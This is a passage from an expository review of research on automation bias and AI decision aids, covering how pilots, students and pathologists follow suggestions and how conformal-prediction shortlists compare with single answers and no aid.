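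Pilots who tried more routes did not reliably make better decisions. Sketchers tried the most in Case 2 and did worst, while the automatic group tried the most in Case 3 and made the most bad choices. How well pilots did seems to have depended on whether they noticed the key fact, which was the wind in Case 2 and the uncertain forecast in Case 3. A suggestion helped when the computer had accounted for that fact and hurt otherwise.

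### What people stop looking at

The flight-planning pilots each worked with a suggestion on only a few cases. In the first life-support experiment, students used an aid for two hours, during which it was right 18 times in a row, so Manzey and colleagues could see how the students' search changed as the aid kept being right.

As the session went on, students kept opening the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis at about the same rate, but they opened fewer of those that were merely useful. This was sensible, since the necessary readings were enough to expose a wrong diagnosis. But which readings are necessary depends on the fault the aid has named, so the aid's answer increasingly determined what students looked at. A student who opens only the necessary readings is testing that answer and has mostly stopped looking for other faults.

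Students also skipped more steps when checking took more work. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest, which required them to adjust the system and watch how it responded. Most of that drop came from students whose aid would carry out the repair itself once they confirmed the diagnosis. These students opened the readings but tended to skip the adjustments.

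All three aids gave the same diagnosis, yet students whose aid carried out the repair took an average of 21 seconds to approve the right one, and the others took about 28. Some of that gap may be the time it takes to find a repair in a menu. The skipped adjustments are harder to explain that way, and they suggest that people check an answer less thoroughly when everything after it is automatic.

An earlier experiment with nearly the same simulation found the reverse. Lorenz and colleagues gave some participants an aid that would act on its own after a fixed interval unless they vetoed it, and these participants spent more time cross-checking than those with a less automated aid. The fixed interval probably explains this, because approving early saved no time and participants could use the wait to check.

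Seeing the aid fail once had a larger effect than a long run of successes. In the second life-support experiment, 9 of the 44 students who had not seen a wrong diagnosis before followed one at the end of the session, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen one at the start. The number of correct diagnoses in between made no clear difference, as six students followed the final wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones and five did so after 20. Showing users an early error may therefore be useful training, although the students used the aid for only hours, while real users work with theirs for years.

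These effects have to be weighed against the aid's accuracy. In the same part of the first experiment, students without an aid identified about 91% of faults correctly, while students with one identified nearly all of the 18 faults that the aid diagnosed correctly. Including the fault that the aid misdiagnosed, where 18 of 42 students followed it, the aided groups were still up to 98% accurate. Judged only by the number of correct diagnoses, the aid was worth having, but that could change if the faults it got wrong were much more dangerous than the others.

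### Would a few suggestions be better than one?

Layton and colleagues propose an optional shortlist in which the computer shows the best route of each kind, such as the best one north of a storm and the best one south of it, and the pilot compares them. They expect this to keep pilots involved, because choosing between routes would require looking at the weather. They call this speculation and did not test it.

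They also warn that pilots may fixate on the routes they are shown and fail to notice that the computer has missed a better one, or that a route on the list is poor. A shortlist might therefore solve the problem of the single default without helping pilots notice a better route that was left off.

Case 3 also gives some reason to doubt that a shortlist would solve the problem. Most of the pilots who received an automatic suggestion already had routes of their own to compare with it, and some still chose the worse route. In a designed shortlist, neither route would have come first or been marked as the computer's recommendation. That could help a good deal if the default caused the poor choices, but if pilots chose badly because they judged routes by turbulence alone, they would probably have made the same choice between two computer-made routes.

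Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman ran an early direct comparison of longer lists, shorter lists and single answers in 2007. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, describe the task and what each version displayed. Participants in a simulated battle had to find the most dangerous enemy unit and pick a friendly unit to engage it. One version of the aid listed the possible pairings with facts such as the distance between the units, and left the decision to the participant. The other three recommended:

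- the "low" version ranked all the possible pairings;
- the "medium" version displayed the top three;
- the "high" version displayed only the best one.

The recommendations were right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other. When they were right, people chose more accurately with them than with the plain list of facts. The gain grew as the list of recommendations got shorter and was largest when people saw only the single best pairing. Correct recommendations also made decisions faster.

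When the recommendations were wrong, accuracy fell steeply whether the aid gave a single answer, a list of three or a ranking of every option. It did not fall this way with the unranked list of facts.

The most telling result is that people missed the right pairing even when they had the complete ranking, which presumably included it lower down. This suggests that the ranking itself misled them, whatever the number of options, and that a ranked shortlist may work much like a single answer despite the alternatives listed below it. How to interpret the result for the list of three depends largely on whether the right pairing was in second or third place or was missing from the list, and Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo do not separate these cases.

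Manzey and colleagues write that the loss in the experiment was greatest when the aid made a single recommendation, whereas Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo stress that it occurred with all three forms. Both can be true, but a shortlist offers some protection against bad advice on the first reading and not much on the second.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo point out that a list of facts keeps the raw data in view, while a recommendation can hide it. This complicates the comparison. People may have done better with the list because nobody had ranked the options for them, or because the evidence was already on the screen and they didn't have to look for it. Parasuraman and colleagues also suggest that people who receive recommendations stop thinking of their own options. That is plausible and matches what the pilots did in Case 1, but the reported results cover accuracy and speed, not how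 people searched.

The loss from wrong advice was larger with the 80% aid than with the 60% aid. People who rarely see an error are less prepared for one. The 80% aid can still be the better choice. Suppose, hypothetically, that people follow 90% of the wrong recommendations from the 80% aid and 60% of those from the 60% aid. In 100 decisions, they would follow 18 wrong recommendations from the 80% aid and 24 from the 60% aid.

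Later experiments with statistically built shortlists account more carefully for cases where the list omits the right answer, because their designers know how often each list contains it. Rovira and colleagues' experiment remains useful because it varied the length of the list and the reliability of the advice in the same task.

### More automation and harder falls

A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments to test the more general idea that an aid that takes over more of a task helps more when it works and does more harm when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Within each experiment, the analysts ranked the aids by degree of automation, which rises when an aid supports a later stage of the work or does more within a stage. A single recommendation counts as more automation than a shortlist, and a shortlist counts as more than a report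 of the facts.

On average, more automation went with better performance while the aids worked, and with worse performance after they broke down and people had to take over by hand. The average rank correlations between degree of automation and performance, on a scale from −1 to +1, were +0.51 before the breakdown and −0.34 after it. In six experiments that compared aids for analysing information with aids that also chose an action, the correlations were +0.68 before and −0.90 after. The analysts concluded that the risk rises most sharply when an aid begins to choose for its user.

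The −0.90 comes from only two of the six experiments, both by Manzey and his colleagues, which weakens it as a warning about single-answer aids. In one of them, the first life-support experiment, the loss of manual skill did not begin where the meta-analysis places it. Students who received only a diagnosis got better at stabilising the system by hand between the start and the end of the session, and so did students who also received a list of repair steps. Only students whose aid had carried out the repairs for them failed to improve. Recommending an action therefore did no visible damage to manual skill in that experiment.

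A breakdown also differs from wrong advice because the user knows that the aid has failed, whereas a wrong diagnosis looks just like a right one. The meta-analysis classed following wrong advice as a loss of situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what the system is doing. For this category, the average correlation was weaker, at −0.29. Five of the eleven experiments pointed towards a loss of awareness, four showed no effect and two pointed towards a gain.

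The pooled figures are also coarse. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the analysts had to work with ranks and treat every non-significant difference as a tie. Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about whether levels of automation predict behaviour in complex work apply here too, since most participants were students in simulations. It is reasonable to expect the lumberjack effect by default when people must take over from a failed system. The effect is much weaker evidence about whether someone will spot one wrong answer, and it can't show whether three options are safer than one.

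### The pull of a suggested number

A pilot has to choose one route, but someone estimating a quantity can move part of the way towards a suggestion. Psychologists call this anchoring. People's estimates shift towards a number they saw early on, even when that number is a bad guide.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured how a suggested answer influenced 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists and most with more than 15 years of experience. Each looked at 20 images of tissue and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because genetic tests can miss a mutation if a sample contains too few tumour cells. Two weeks later the participants judged the same images again with an estimate from a working AI model on the screen. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made sizeable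 errors on the rest.

The usual measure of anchoring is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − own first estimate) / (advice − own first estimate)

If a pathologist's first estimate is 20%, the AI's is 40% and the pathologist's final estimate is 30%, the weight given to the AI's advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and a weight of 1 means the person adopted it completely.

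Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 560 aided estimates and found a weight of 0.55 on the pathologists' own earlier estimates and 0.44 on the AI's. If a pathologist first estimated 20% and the AI estimated 40%, the final estimate would be about 0.55 × 20 + 0.44 × 40 = 28.6%, leaving aside the model's constant term.

A shift of that size can matter even though the pathologist moved less than halfway to the AI's estimate. The researchers scored each estimate by whether it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. If the true figure is 22%, the pathologist was right at first and is now wrong.

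By this score, participants switched to the AI's side of the line in 67 of the 560 cases. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of them and overturned a correct judgement in 38. But the AI's advice reduced the average error in their estimates, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when people had as long as they liked and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they were rushed. Which result matters more depends on how the laboratory uses the estimate.

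Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is the 38 overturned judgements as a share of all the aided estimates. As with the knee X-rays, the rate would be higher if it counted only the cases in which the AI was wrong.

It is harder to say how much of the movement the AI caused, because everyone worked alone first and then with the AI, and nobody made a second set of estimates without it. People who judge an image twice often give two different numbers, so some of the 38 would probably have crossed the 25% line anyway. The weight of 0.44 may also overstate the suggestion's effect. The AI and the pathologists were looking at the same tissue, so when a first estimate was far from the AI's figure, a second unaided estimate would also have tended to be closer to it. A group that repeated the task without the AI would show how much of the 0.44 was due to the suggestion.

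Giving the AI's estimate a weight near one half can be reasonable, because the average of two equally good, independent estimates is usually better than either. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards advice, which is often too little. More worryingly, participants still moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own. They moved less in those cases, so they could partly tell good advice from bad.

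### Time pressure

Participants judged half of the images in each round under a ten-second countdown. With the countdown, the weight they gave the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight they gave their own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. A separate test of each person's average reliance also showed a significant increase.

There were 19 overturned judgements with the countdown and 19 without it. The errors in those cases were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points from the truth compared with 19.4, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But with 19 cases in each condition and errors that varied widely in both, the difference could well be due to chance. The evidence that hurried people rely more on a suggestion is stronger than the evidence that they make worse mistakes because of it.

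A countdown on each image also differs from the time pressure in a busy pathology department, which comes from the number of samples waiting. Staff there can decide which samples to examine for longer, so they may use time saved on easy cases to check the hard ones properly, which a fixed ten seconds per image does not allow.

More experienced participants gave the AI's estimates less weight. Participants who had felt sure of their unaided estimates did the same, but this relationship was weaker. People who felt confident while the AI's estimate was on the screen relied on it more, perhaps because agreeing with the AI had made them confident. These results don't show that experienced pathologists are better at catching the AI's errors, because they may discount its good estimates as much as its bad ones.

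## How shortlists are built and what they do to accuracy

The simplest shortlist always shows a fixed number of the model's most probable answers, such as three or ten, however hard the case is. The designer finds out only afterwards how often the list contains the right answer, which is called its coverage. In conformal prediction, which Vovk and colleagues developed around the turn of the century, the designer chooses the coverage in advance and the length of the list varies from case to case.

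### Building a list step by step

The common version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained model and a separate set of cases with known answers, called calibration cases. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe its three steps in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*.

1. Score each calibration case. The score is one minus the model's probability for the true answer, so a high score means that the model gave the truth little chance.
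2. Choose an error rate, *α*. With *m* calibration cases, sort the scores and take the ⌈(*m* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. The half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
3. For a new case, score every possible answer in the same way, and list each answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose a hospital has 19 old chest scans with confirmed diagnoses and wants lists that miss the right answer at most 10% of the time. Then *m* is 19, *α* is 0.1, and the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest of the 19 scores is 0.85, a diagnosis makes the list when the model gives it a probability of at least 15%.

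| Diagnosis | Easy scan: probability | Easy scan: score | Hard scan: probability | Hard scan: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 0.96 | **0.04** | 0.35 | **0.65** |
| Tuberculosis | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.25 | **0.75** |
| Fungal infection | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.16 | **0.84** |
| Sarcoidosis | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Harmless scar | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The scores in bold are within the threshold. The easy scan's list has one diagnosis, lung cancer, and the hard scan's list has three. Sarcoidosis misses the hard scan's list by 0.01.

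If the new scan comes from the same mix of patients and scanners as the 19 old ones, the score of its true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a ranking of all 20 scores. In 18 of those places the score is at or below the threshold, so the true diagnosis has a 90% chance of being on the list.

Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee holds even when the model is poor, though the lists get longer. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a comparison of methods for screening eye disease, some lists built from a model's raw probabilities contained the right answer in at most 0.2% of cases, and conformal prediction still brought coverage close to the target. The guarantee does depend on new cases resembling the calibration cases, so a new scanner or a different group of patients can break it. There must also be enough calibration cases for the lists to be useful. A hospital that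 asked for 96% coverage with only 19 calibration scans would need the 20th smallest of 19 scores, which doesn't exist, so the rule would list every diagnosis.

The main experiments with users, described below, used lists built with RAPS, a variant with a more elaborate score. RAPS adds up the probabilities from the most likely answer down to the true one and penalises unlikely answers to keep the lists short.

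### What the guarantee promises

The 90% is an average over many possible sets of calibration cases and many new patients, so it does not apply to any one list. If the probabilities in the table were exactly right, the easy scan's list would have a 96% chance of containing the true diagnosis, and the hard scan's list would have only a 76% chance.

People who work on conformal prediction also misread its confidence levels. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) says that a list of diseases B and D at 95% confidence means there is a 95% probability that the patient has B or D. Hullman and colleagues consider this kind of reading a mistake and compare it to the common misreading of confidence intervals. The mistake matters most in hard cases, where a doctor who takes the figure literally may be far too sure that the right disease is on the list.

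Coverage also varies by chance around the average, especially when the calibration set is small. With 19 cases, there is about an 8% chance that the threshold's long-run coverage will be below 80%. With 1,000 cases, long-run coverage is typically within about one percentage point of the target. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the guarantee may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on too few calibration cases, because in theory it holds for any number.

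A list can keep answers that a single-answer aid would drop. In *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026), a model classified people as healthy or as having Parkinson's disease or atypical parkinsonism. Its most probable label was right for only 53 of the 513 people with atypical parkinsonism. Conformal lists from the same model included that diagnosis for 503 of them, with an average length of 1.85 labels out of a possible three. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) found that when cancer models' top answer was wrong, the list still contained the right one 79.7% of the time.

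No doctor used the lists in either study, so these figures show only how often a list contained the correct answer, not how often a doctor would have chosen it.

### Lists compared with no aid

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomised controlled trial to test whether conformal lists help people. They recruited 450 people online for three tasks. Some named an everyday object photographed from an awkward angle, which they saw for 0.22 seconds. Some picked the emotion in a Reddit comment, and others said what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. Each task had 10 or 20 possible answers.

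In each task, 50 people had no aid, 50 saw the model's top three answers and 50 saw a conformal list. The researchers set the conformal lists to have about the same coverage as the top-three lists, and told participants what that coverage was. Participants could choose any answer, listed or not.

The table gives the differences in accuracy as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread between people. By convention, a *d* of 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one.

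| Comparison | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three answers over no aid | 0.3 (not significant) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Conformal list over no aid | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Conformal list over three answers | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

People were more accurate with conformal lists than with fixed ones on all three tasks. They were also clearly faster on the names task than people with fixed lists or no aid (*d* = 0.9 for both comparisons). On the other two tasks the differences in speed were not significant, and people with no aid finished the emotions task fastest.

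The control group had no aid, so the experiment does not compare a shortlist with a single answer, but it offers indirect evidence. The conformal lists averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 answers. Many had only one, and their advantage over fixed lists was largest in those cases. The model's confidence was high there, and people with a fixed list saw the same answer next to two wrong ones. Part of the benefit of a conformal list over a fixed one is therefore that it gives a single answer when the case is easy.

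The model's own accuracy is another reason not to conclude from this result that shortlists work better than single answers. On the emotions task, people with conformal lists got 59.1% right, while someone who accepted the model's top answer every time would have got 67.2%. The model alone was also more accurate than the aided participants on the names task, but not on the objects task, where even people without an aid did better than the model.

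Cresswell and colleagues also measured how often people picked an answer from the list. With conformal lists, the rate was within about one percentage point of the stated coverage on every task. With fixed lists, it was up to three points higher. They suggest that when list length varies, people can use it to judge when to trust the list. They may be right, but people with conformal lists chose an answer outside the list in only 1% to 8% of cases, depending on the task. Doing so helps only if the list is wrong in those cases, and the overall rate can't show whether it was.

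### Lists compared with one answer

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) directly compared single answers with shortlists. They asked 599 people to label photographs, with 1,000 possible labels. One group had no aid, a second saw the model's top answer, a third saw its top ten, and a fourth saw a conformal list with a 95% coverage target. Everyone could search the full set of labels and earned 25 cents for each correct answer.

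Each participant labelled 16 pictures. Four were ordinary photographs of the kind used to train and calibrate the model. The researchers had distorted the other 12 with heavy blur, snow or frost, which made them unfamiliar to the model. Half the pictures were easy and half were hard, meaning that the model gave the true label a low probability.

Across all the pictures, people got 41% right with no aid, 63% with one answer, 64% with ten answers and 66% with a conformal list. The three formats differ little overall, but lists did much better than single answers on some pictures and much worse on others.

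| Pictures | Average length of conformal list | How often the single answer was right | Accuracy: one answer | Accuracy: ten answers | Accuracy: conformal list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, distorted | 5 or 28 | 100% | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Hard, ordinary, shorter lists | 8 | 40% | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Hard, distorted, shorter lists | 30 | 0% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Hard, distorted, longer lists | 91 | 10% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

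The third column explains most of this. The single answer was right for every easy picture in the experiment, so a list could only add wrong labels, which people sometimes chose. On hard pictures the single answer was usually wrong, while the conformal list contained the right label nine times out of ten. People chose that label often enough to be more accurate with the list than with the single answer.

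The size of these gaps depends on how the researchers chose the pictures. They sorted them by how well the model did, so its top answer was bound to fail often on the hard ones. For the distorted pictures, averaging the last two rows, accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower with lists than with single answers on easy pictures and about 19 points higher on hard ones. At those rates, lists do better overall once more than about a third of the pictures are hard, so a designer has to estimate how many hard cases the aid will be used on.

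A list also did not always beat having no aid. On the hard distorted pictures with the longest lists, people with no aid scored 52.2%, about the same as people with a list of 91 labels, and better than people shown a single answer or ten answers. On the pictures with lists of around 30 labels, people with no aid scored 23.6%, and people with the conformal list did clearly better.

The comparison is complicated because people who saw one answer or ten also saw the model's confidence in each, while people with a conformal list did not. Zhang and colleagues think these confidence scores may have helped on easy pictures. The conformal guarantee also didn't strictly apply to the distorted pictures, since they were unlike the calibration cases. In the experiment, the lists still contained the right label for all the easy distorted pictures and 90% of the hard ones. In other samples, they contained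 it about 80% of the time. Another kind of distortion might have lowered that rate further and made the lists less useful.

### Who looked beyond the output?

The same experiment has some of the few figures on how format changes what people do before they accept an answer. About 60% of the people who saw one answer searched a map of related labels for a better match, compared with 23% and 28% in the two groups with longer displays. On ordinary pictures, 39% of people with one answer took every label from the display, compared with 90% of those with conformal lists and 95% of those with ten answers.

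People given a single answer looked elsewhere more often than people given a list, the opposite of what one might expect if a single answer makes people passive and a list makes them think. When the single answer was obviously wrong, they had no alternative and had to search, whereas a list usually had something plausible on it.

The figures for taking every label from the display need careful interpretation, because a person's own first idea is far more likely to be among ten labels than to match a single label shown alone. Browsing the map of labels is a search for other answers, which isn't quite the same as checking one. The evidence for or against an answer was in the photograph, which everyone had in front of them. The experiment shows that lists kept people within the options on display, but it doesn't establish whether they looked less carefully at the photograph.

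Participants also overvalued the aids. At the end, they said how much they would pay to use the same display again. The average ranged from $1.70 to $1.84 across formats, although the display had earned them less than a dollar more than they would have made without it.

### Trust without accuracy

An earlier and much smaller study, *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (Babbar, Bhatt and Weller, 2022), found that people rated lists as more useful than single answers but were no more accurate with them. Thirty participants labelled 18 small photographs. Half the participants saw a single answer and the other half saw a conformal list. Both groups got 76% right. On a ten-point scale, people with lists rated their trust in the model at 8.0, compared with 5.9 for people with single answers, and rated the usefulness of its output at 6.9, compared with 5.4.

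With 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference in accuracy. But its design favoured lists. The researchers picked the 18 photographs so that, for six of them, the single answer was wrong and the list contained the right label. That proportion fairly reflected a model that was right about 65% of the time, though Cresswell and colleagues object that hand-picking photographs invalidates the coverage guarantee. Even with those six chances to do better, the list group showed no clear gain in accuracy on average.

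The rise in trust might be reasonable, since a list that usually contains the right answer is wrong less often than a single label. But trust and usefulness rose in this study while accuracy did not change, so asking users which format they prefer may not show which one makes them more accurate.

### How much does length matter?

Conformal lists can become very long when there are many possible answers. MIT CSAIL's *Making AI models more trustworthy for high-stakes settings* gives the example of a model that sorts animals into 10,000 species and offers 200 candidates for one photograph.

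How much a long list harms accuracy depends on the reader. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) compares two imaginary readers. An expert who always recognises the right answer when it is listed is right as often as the list contains it, a rate called coverage, however long the list is. Someone who picks from the list at random is right at a rate of coverage divided by list length. With 90% coverage and 30 labels, the expert is right 90% of the time and the guesser 3%. Zhang and colleagues' participants scored 45% with such lists, about midway between the two.

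Their participants also did worse with longer lists on hard ordinary pictures, scoring 74.2% with about 8 labels and 52.8% with about 52. Length does not explain all of the drop, because a conformal list is long when the case is difficult for the model, and such cases tend to be difficult for people too. In Cresswell and colleagues' experiment, even people who saw no list did worse on the cases that would have had long ones.

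To isolate the effect of length, a researcher has to change the list while keeping the case the same. Cresswell and colleagues tried this on the emotions task by using the same model to build slightly longer lists, averaging 2.77 answers instead of 2.49. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, but with 50 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. People did about equally well with lists of the same length in both versions, but the longer version had fewer single-answer lists, on which people did best.

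Babbar and colleagues found a larger difference in a second experiment, with 60 people. They trained a model to leave some pictures to the user without any list. Removing the uncertain cases makes the threshold stricter and the remaining lists shorter. In one of their tests, leaving out 20% of pictures cut the average list from 3.75 labels to 2.36. Participants labelled 12 photographs for which both the short and the long list contained the right answer. They got 88% right with the short lists and 81% with the long ones, a difference just short of statistical significance. They chose a wrong label from the list 6% of the time with short lists and 19% with long ones.

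List length probably does matter, though there is less direct evidence for this than the popularity of short lists would suggest. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents a method that produces as many one-answer lists as it can at a given coverage, because longer lists may need extra human work. This is sensible for a system meant to save labour. But if the list is meant to make users compare options, a single answer gives them nothing to compare, and when it is wrong, it looks like any other wrong single answer.

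### Evidence from professionals

Nearly all of these participants were members of the public labelling pictures or short texts. A doctor reading a scan knows much more about the task than they did, and might be more like the expert who recognises the right answer on sight.

In *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) tested lists on cardiologists reading electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The lists improved diagnostic accuracy, with a *d* of 0.53 on complex cases and 0.67 among cardiologists with less than ten years' experience. Adding case-specific written explanations helped further. This fits the picture-labelling results, since the benefit was clearest on hard cases and among less experienced readers. The results would favour lists over single answers only if the study compared lists with single answers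 rather than with no aid.

Studies from 2026 have mostly compared shortlists with professionals' opinions and have not yet tested professionals using them. The Digital Pathology Association's *PV26 Schedule of Events* (2026) includes a study of a tool for diagnosing skin samples. In 56 cases where pathologists had split three to two over the diagnosis, the tool's list also contained the minority's diagnosis 64.3% of the time. This is promising because a single answer could have given only one of the two diagnoses. The researchers say that only real use will show how such lists affect pathologists' work.

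Lists do not always reflect experts' doubts well. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, experts gave each image of cervical tissue every label they thought might apply. The conformal lists exactly matched the experts' sets in only about a third of cases. Lists can reach their coverage target and still contain different alternatives from the ones a specialist would consider.

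### What should a user do with a list?

Hullman and colleagues argue that the best way to use a bare list of possible diseases is "underdefined", even in theory, because the list doesn't show which diseases are more likely. If a model instead gives a doctor an accurate probability for each disease, and the doctor has no other information, the best decision follows from the probabilities and the harm each mistake would do.

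One of their examples illustrates the problem, with diseases substituted here for its abstract states. Before seeing any list, a doctor assigns a patient probabilities of 1/2 for sarcoidosis, 1/3 for tuberculosis and 1/6 for lung cancer. A list with 95% coverage then names tuberculosis and lung cancer, but not sarcoidosis. The doctor could reasonably respond in several ways.

- Use the list to revise the earlier opinion. The two listed diseases share 95% in their old proportions, which gives tuberculosis 63%, lung cancer 32% and sarcoidosis 5%.
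- Use the list to narrow the options, forget sarcoidosis and treat the other two as equally likely.
- Prepare for the worst. If missing a cancer would do the most harm, the doctor acts on lung cancer first.

The doctor who revises would start with tuberculosis, the one who narrows might choose between the diagnoses at random, and the cautious one would order a biopsy. The revising doctor has also mistaken 95% for the chance that this particular list is right.

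A user who had seen hundreds of these lists, and what the patients turned out to have, would hardly need the coverage figure, because they would know how often "tuberculosis or lung cancer" had meant tuberculosis. A user who knew exactly how scans relate to diseases would learn nothing from the list. Lists therefore make sense for people who know something about the case but not everything, and theory gives no single rule for these users.

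Hullman and colleagues do not conclude that designers should abandon lists, because people may not use probabilities ideally either. Cautious users also have a clearer rule for acting on a list. Kiyani and colleagues proved in 2025 that if someone wants to limit the worst outcome and knows only the list and its coverage, their best action is the one whose worst result across the listed answers is least bad. This rule may be much better suited to a doctor deciding which dangerous disease to test for than to a person sorting photographs.

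The argument also applies to single answers. "Lung cancer" with no probability attached gives the doctor even less information than a list. Hullman and colleagues show that accurate probabilities have an advantage over both, as long as the user has no important information that the model lacks, but a doctor who has examined the patient often has such information.

They also object that accuracy treats all mistakes as equal and counts a sensible decision as wrong if the patient turns out to have the less likely disease. A doctor who follows up a suspicious mole as melanoma may be acting sensibly even if psoriasis is more likely. This objection applies to every experiment in this section. Accuracy remains the fairest common measure for sorting pictures, where all wrong labels are equally serious, but it could rank formats wrongly in medicine.

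### Lists designed around the user

A designer can study how people use a list and build it accordingly, even if nobody can say how they should use it. De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024) take this approach for binding shortlists in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*. They start with a table of how often people working alone mistake each answer for each of the others.

A small example shows what this can change. Three answers, A, B and C, have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The user never confuses B with C but often confuses either of them with A:

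- if the truth is A, the user picks at random from whatever is listed;
- if the truth is B and A is also listed, the user picks B 60% of the time;
- if the truth is C and A is also listed, the user picks C 60% of the time.

With all three answers on the list, the user is right in 0.40 × 1/3 + 0.35 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 49% of cases. With only B and C, the user is always right when the truth is B or C, which is 60% of cases. The best list therefore leaves out A, the most probable answer. A conformal list always includes A, because it adds answers in order of probability.

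The example also shows that higher coverage doesn't always mean higher accuracy, since the list of three has 100% coverage and the better list has 60%. But if A is lung cancer, the better list guarantees that every patient with cancer gets the wrong diagnosis. This is a severe form of the weakness that Hullman and colleagues point out, and it arises because the method maximises the number of right answers.

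De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best list, or even approximating it, is computationally intractable in general. They propose a shortcut that builds lists one answer at a time, always adding the answer that most improves the user's predicted accuracy, and keeps the best list found. They tested it with simulated users who labelled distorted photographs from 16 options. On the most distorted photographs, these users scored 87.4% with the new lists, 86.0% with the best conformal lists and 60.3% with no list. On the least distorted, they scored 95.7% with both kinds of list.

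The gain over conformal lists is modest, and the test favored the method because the simulated users made mistakes in exactly the way it assumes, although their rates of confusion came from real people. Real users may behave differently once the list changes, and might also grow suspicious of lists that keep leaving out the obvious answer. As a reply to Hullman and colleagues, the method replaces the question of what users should do with a prediction of what they will do, so its success depends on how accurate that prediction is.

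Another approach uses what the user already thinks about the case. In *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) had 50 online workers estimate how many shapes of one kind were in a cluttered image. After a one-second look, each worker proposed three consecutive numbers. An AI that had seen a noisy version of the image replied with its own list, and the worker could revise the guess after another brief look.

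The system separately controls how often the list drops a right answer the worker already had and how often it fails to supply one the worker lacked. After each image, the system receives the true count. If either error has been too common, it loosens the threshold for that error so that later lists include more numbers. This requires no theory of how people use lists, but it needs quick feedback about the right answer, which a hospital may not get for months.

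Workers responded strongly to what was on the list. In one version of the system, workers who started without the right number ended up with it in 35.8% of trials when the list included it and in 6.4% when it did not. In another version, workers who started with the right number gave it up in 35.3% of trials when a list left it out, compared with 5.1% otherwise.

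## When the right answer is not on the list

The workers who gave up a correct number because the list left it out had at least thought of it. Many shortlist users never think of the missing answer because they are busy comparing the listed ones. If the list omits sarcoidosis, the doctor has to think of it from memory.

Whether a doctor thinks of sarcoidosis when it isn't on the list may depend on how they use the list. Hullman and colleagues note that in Zhang and colleagues' photograph experiment, some people described settling on a label and then looking for it on the list, while others described letting the list limit the labels they considered. A doctor who settles on sarcoidosis first will see that it's missing, but then has to work out whether the list or the diagnosis is wrong. A doctor who starts from the list may never think of sarcoidosis.

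If the right answer is missing from a binding shortlist, users are certain to fail because they must choose from the list, while an optional shortlist lets them look elsewhere. Despite this risk, binding shortlists did better than optional ones in the largest experiment to compare the two.

### Binding lists against optional ones

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, collected 194,407 labels from 2,751 people online. Participants identified what was shown in photographs distorted with visual noise, choosing from 16 options such as a bear, a clock or a truck. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time. The top answer from the classifier that supplied the lists was right 84.8% of the time.

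For each of 1,200 photographs, the researchers collected answers for every list that conformal prediction could build from this classifier, which let them calculate people's accuracy at any coverage setting. In the binding version, participants could pick only a listed label. In the optional version, the researchers encouraged them to pick a listed label but also let them give any other label through an "Other" button.

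Binding lists gave higher accuracy at all settings that performed well. At the strictest settings, many lists were empty. When a list was empty, people could choose freely in both versions, so the difference between them disappeared.

Binding lists can only have had an advantage when they contained the right answer, because nobody can be right with a binding list that lacks it. With the "Other" button, people must have lost more right answers on lists that contained the answer than they gained on lists that didn't.

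According to the paper's appendix, people with optional lists found an unlisted right answer less often than they missed a listed one. This comparison can't settle the matter alone, because the misses include people who stayed on a list that contained the right answer but picked the wrong label, which they could also have done with a binding list. Together with the accuracy results, though, it supports the explanation that people left lists that contained the right answer more often than they found the right answer by leaving lists that lacked it.

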